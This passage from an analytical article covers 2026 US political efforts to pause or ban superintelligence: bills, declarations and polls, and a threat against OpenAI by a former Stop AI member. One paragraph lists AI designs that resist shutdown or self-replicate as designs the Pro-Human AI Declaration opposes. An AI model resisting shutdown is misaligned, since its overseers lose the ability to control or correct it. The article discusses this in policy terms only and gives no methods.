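Coxon's resignation changed at least one politician's position within a day. Abdul El-Sayed, an epidemiologist and the Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, had published an AI plan in July that called for a regulator like the Food and Drug Administration. In Common Dreams' *Warning AI 'Could Mean the Demise of Humanity,' El-Sayed Backs Development Pause* (2026), he says the plan didn't go far enough and supports the pause that Sanders had urged in August. Other Democrats chose regulation. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, announced his own plan the day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill.

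Sanders and Casar wanted a ban to be a top priority for Democrats if they won back Congress in the November midterms (Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*). Concern extended beyond the left. Miotti quotes Vice President JD Vance as telling AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop". In July members of both parties sponsored an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their increasingly autonomous systems. The act would restrict companies much less than a ban, because they could still build any system they were able to shut down.

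The Pro-Human AI Declaration, issued by a broad coalition earlier in 2026, combines these approaches. It calls for off switches on powerful AI and for a prohibition on superintelligence with the same conditions as the 2025 Statement. It also opposes AI designs that can replicate themselves, improve themselves without supervision or resist being shut down. Most of these abilities are specific enough for inspectors to look for, unlike a threshold based on comparison with human intelligence.

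Campaigners often cite a 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute in which 64% of American adults opposed developing superhuman AI for now. The 64% includes both people who wanted developers to wait until it was proven safe and controllable and people who wanted it never built. The poll is good evidence of public support for the 2025 Statement, which has a similar condition, but weaker evidence of support for the permanent ban that Sanders and Casar propose. The institute also organised the Statement, so it had an interest in the result. More importantly, "until it is proven safe" is easy to agree with when the question mentions no drawbacks. Support might fall if pollsters asked about a ban that China ignored, or one that delayed new medicines.

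According to a Common Dreams headline, 63% of Americans fear that AI could end humanity. This suggests that worry is widespread, but "could" includes small chances. Someone who puts the chance at 1% might be among the 63% and still prefer safety tests to a ban.

People's views on data centres are stronger and easier to interpret, because the question is about their own neighbourhood. In the August poll that The New Republic cited, 75% of the public opposed data centres in their communities. Those people wouldn't necessarily support a national moratorium, and some might even accept a local data centre that lowered their electricity bills. With his March bill, Sanders is trying to turn this local opposition into support for national limits on AI. The bill might lose many of those supporters once companies had dealt with electricity costs, noise and water use.

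Violence could destroy public support for the campaigners. In November 2025 OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices after a reported threat from a former member of Stop AI. The group said he had assaulted another member and renounced non-violence, and that it had expelled him and warned the police. This response was sensible even for someone certain that superintelligence would kill everyone, because an attack on one company would leave its competitors free to continue and make legislators less willing to be seen with people asking for a ban.
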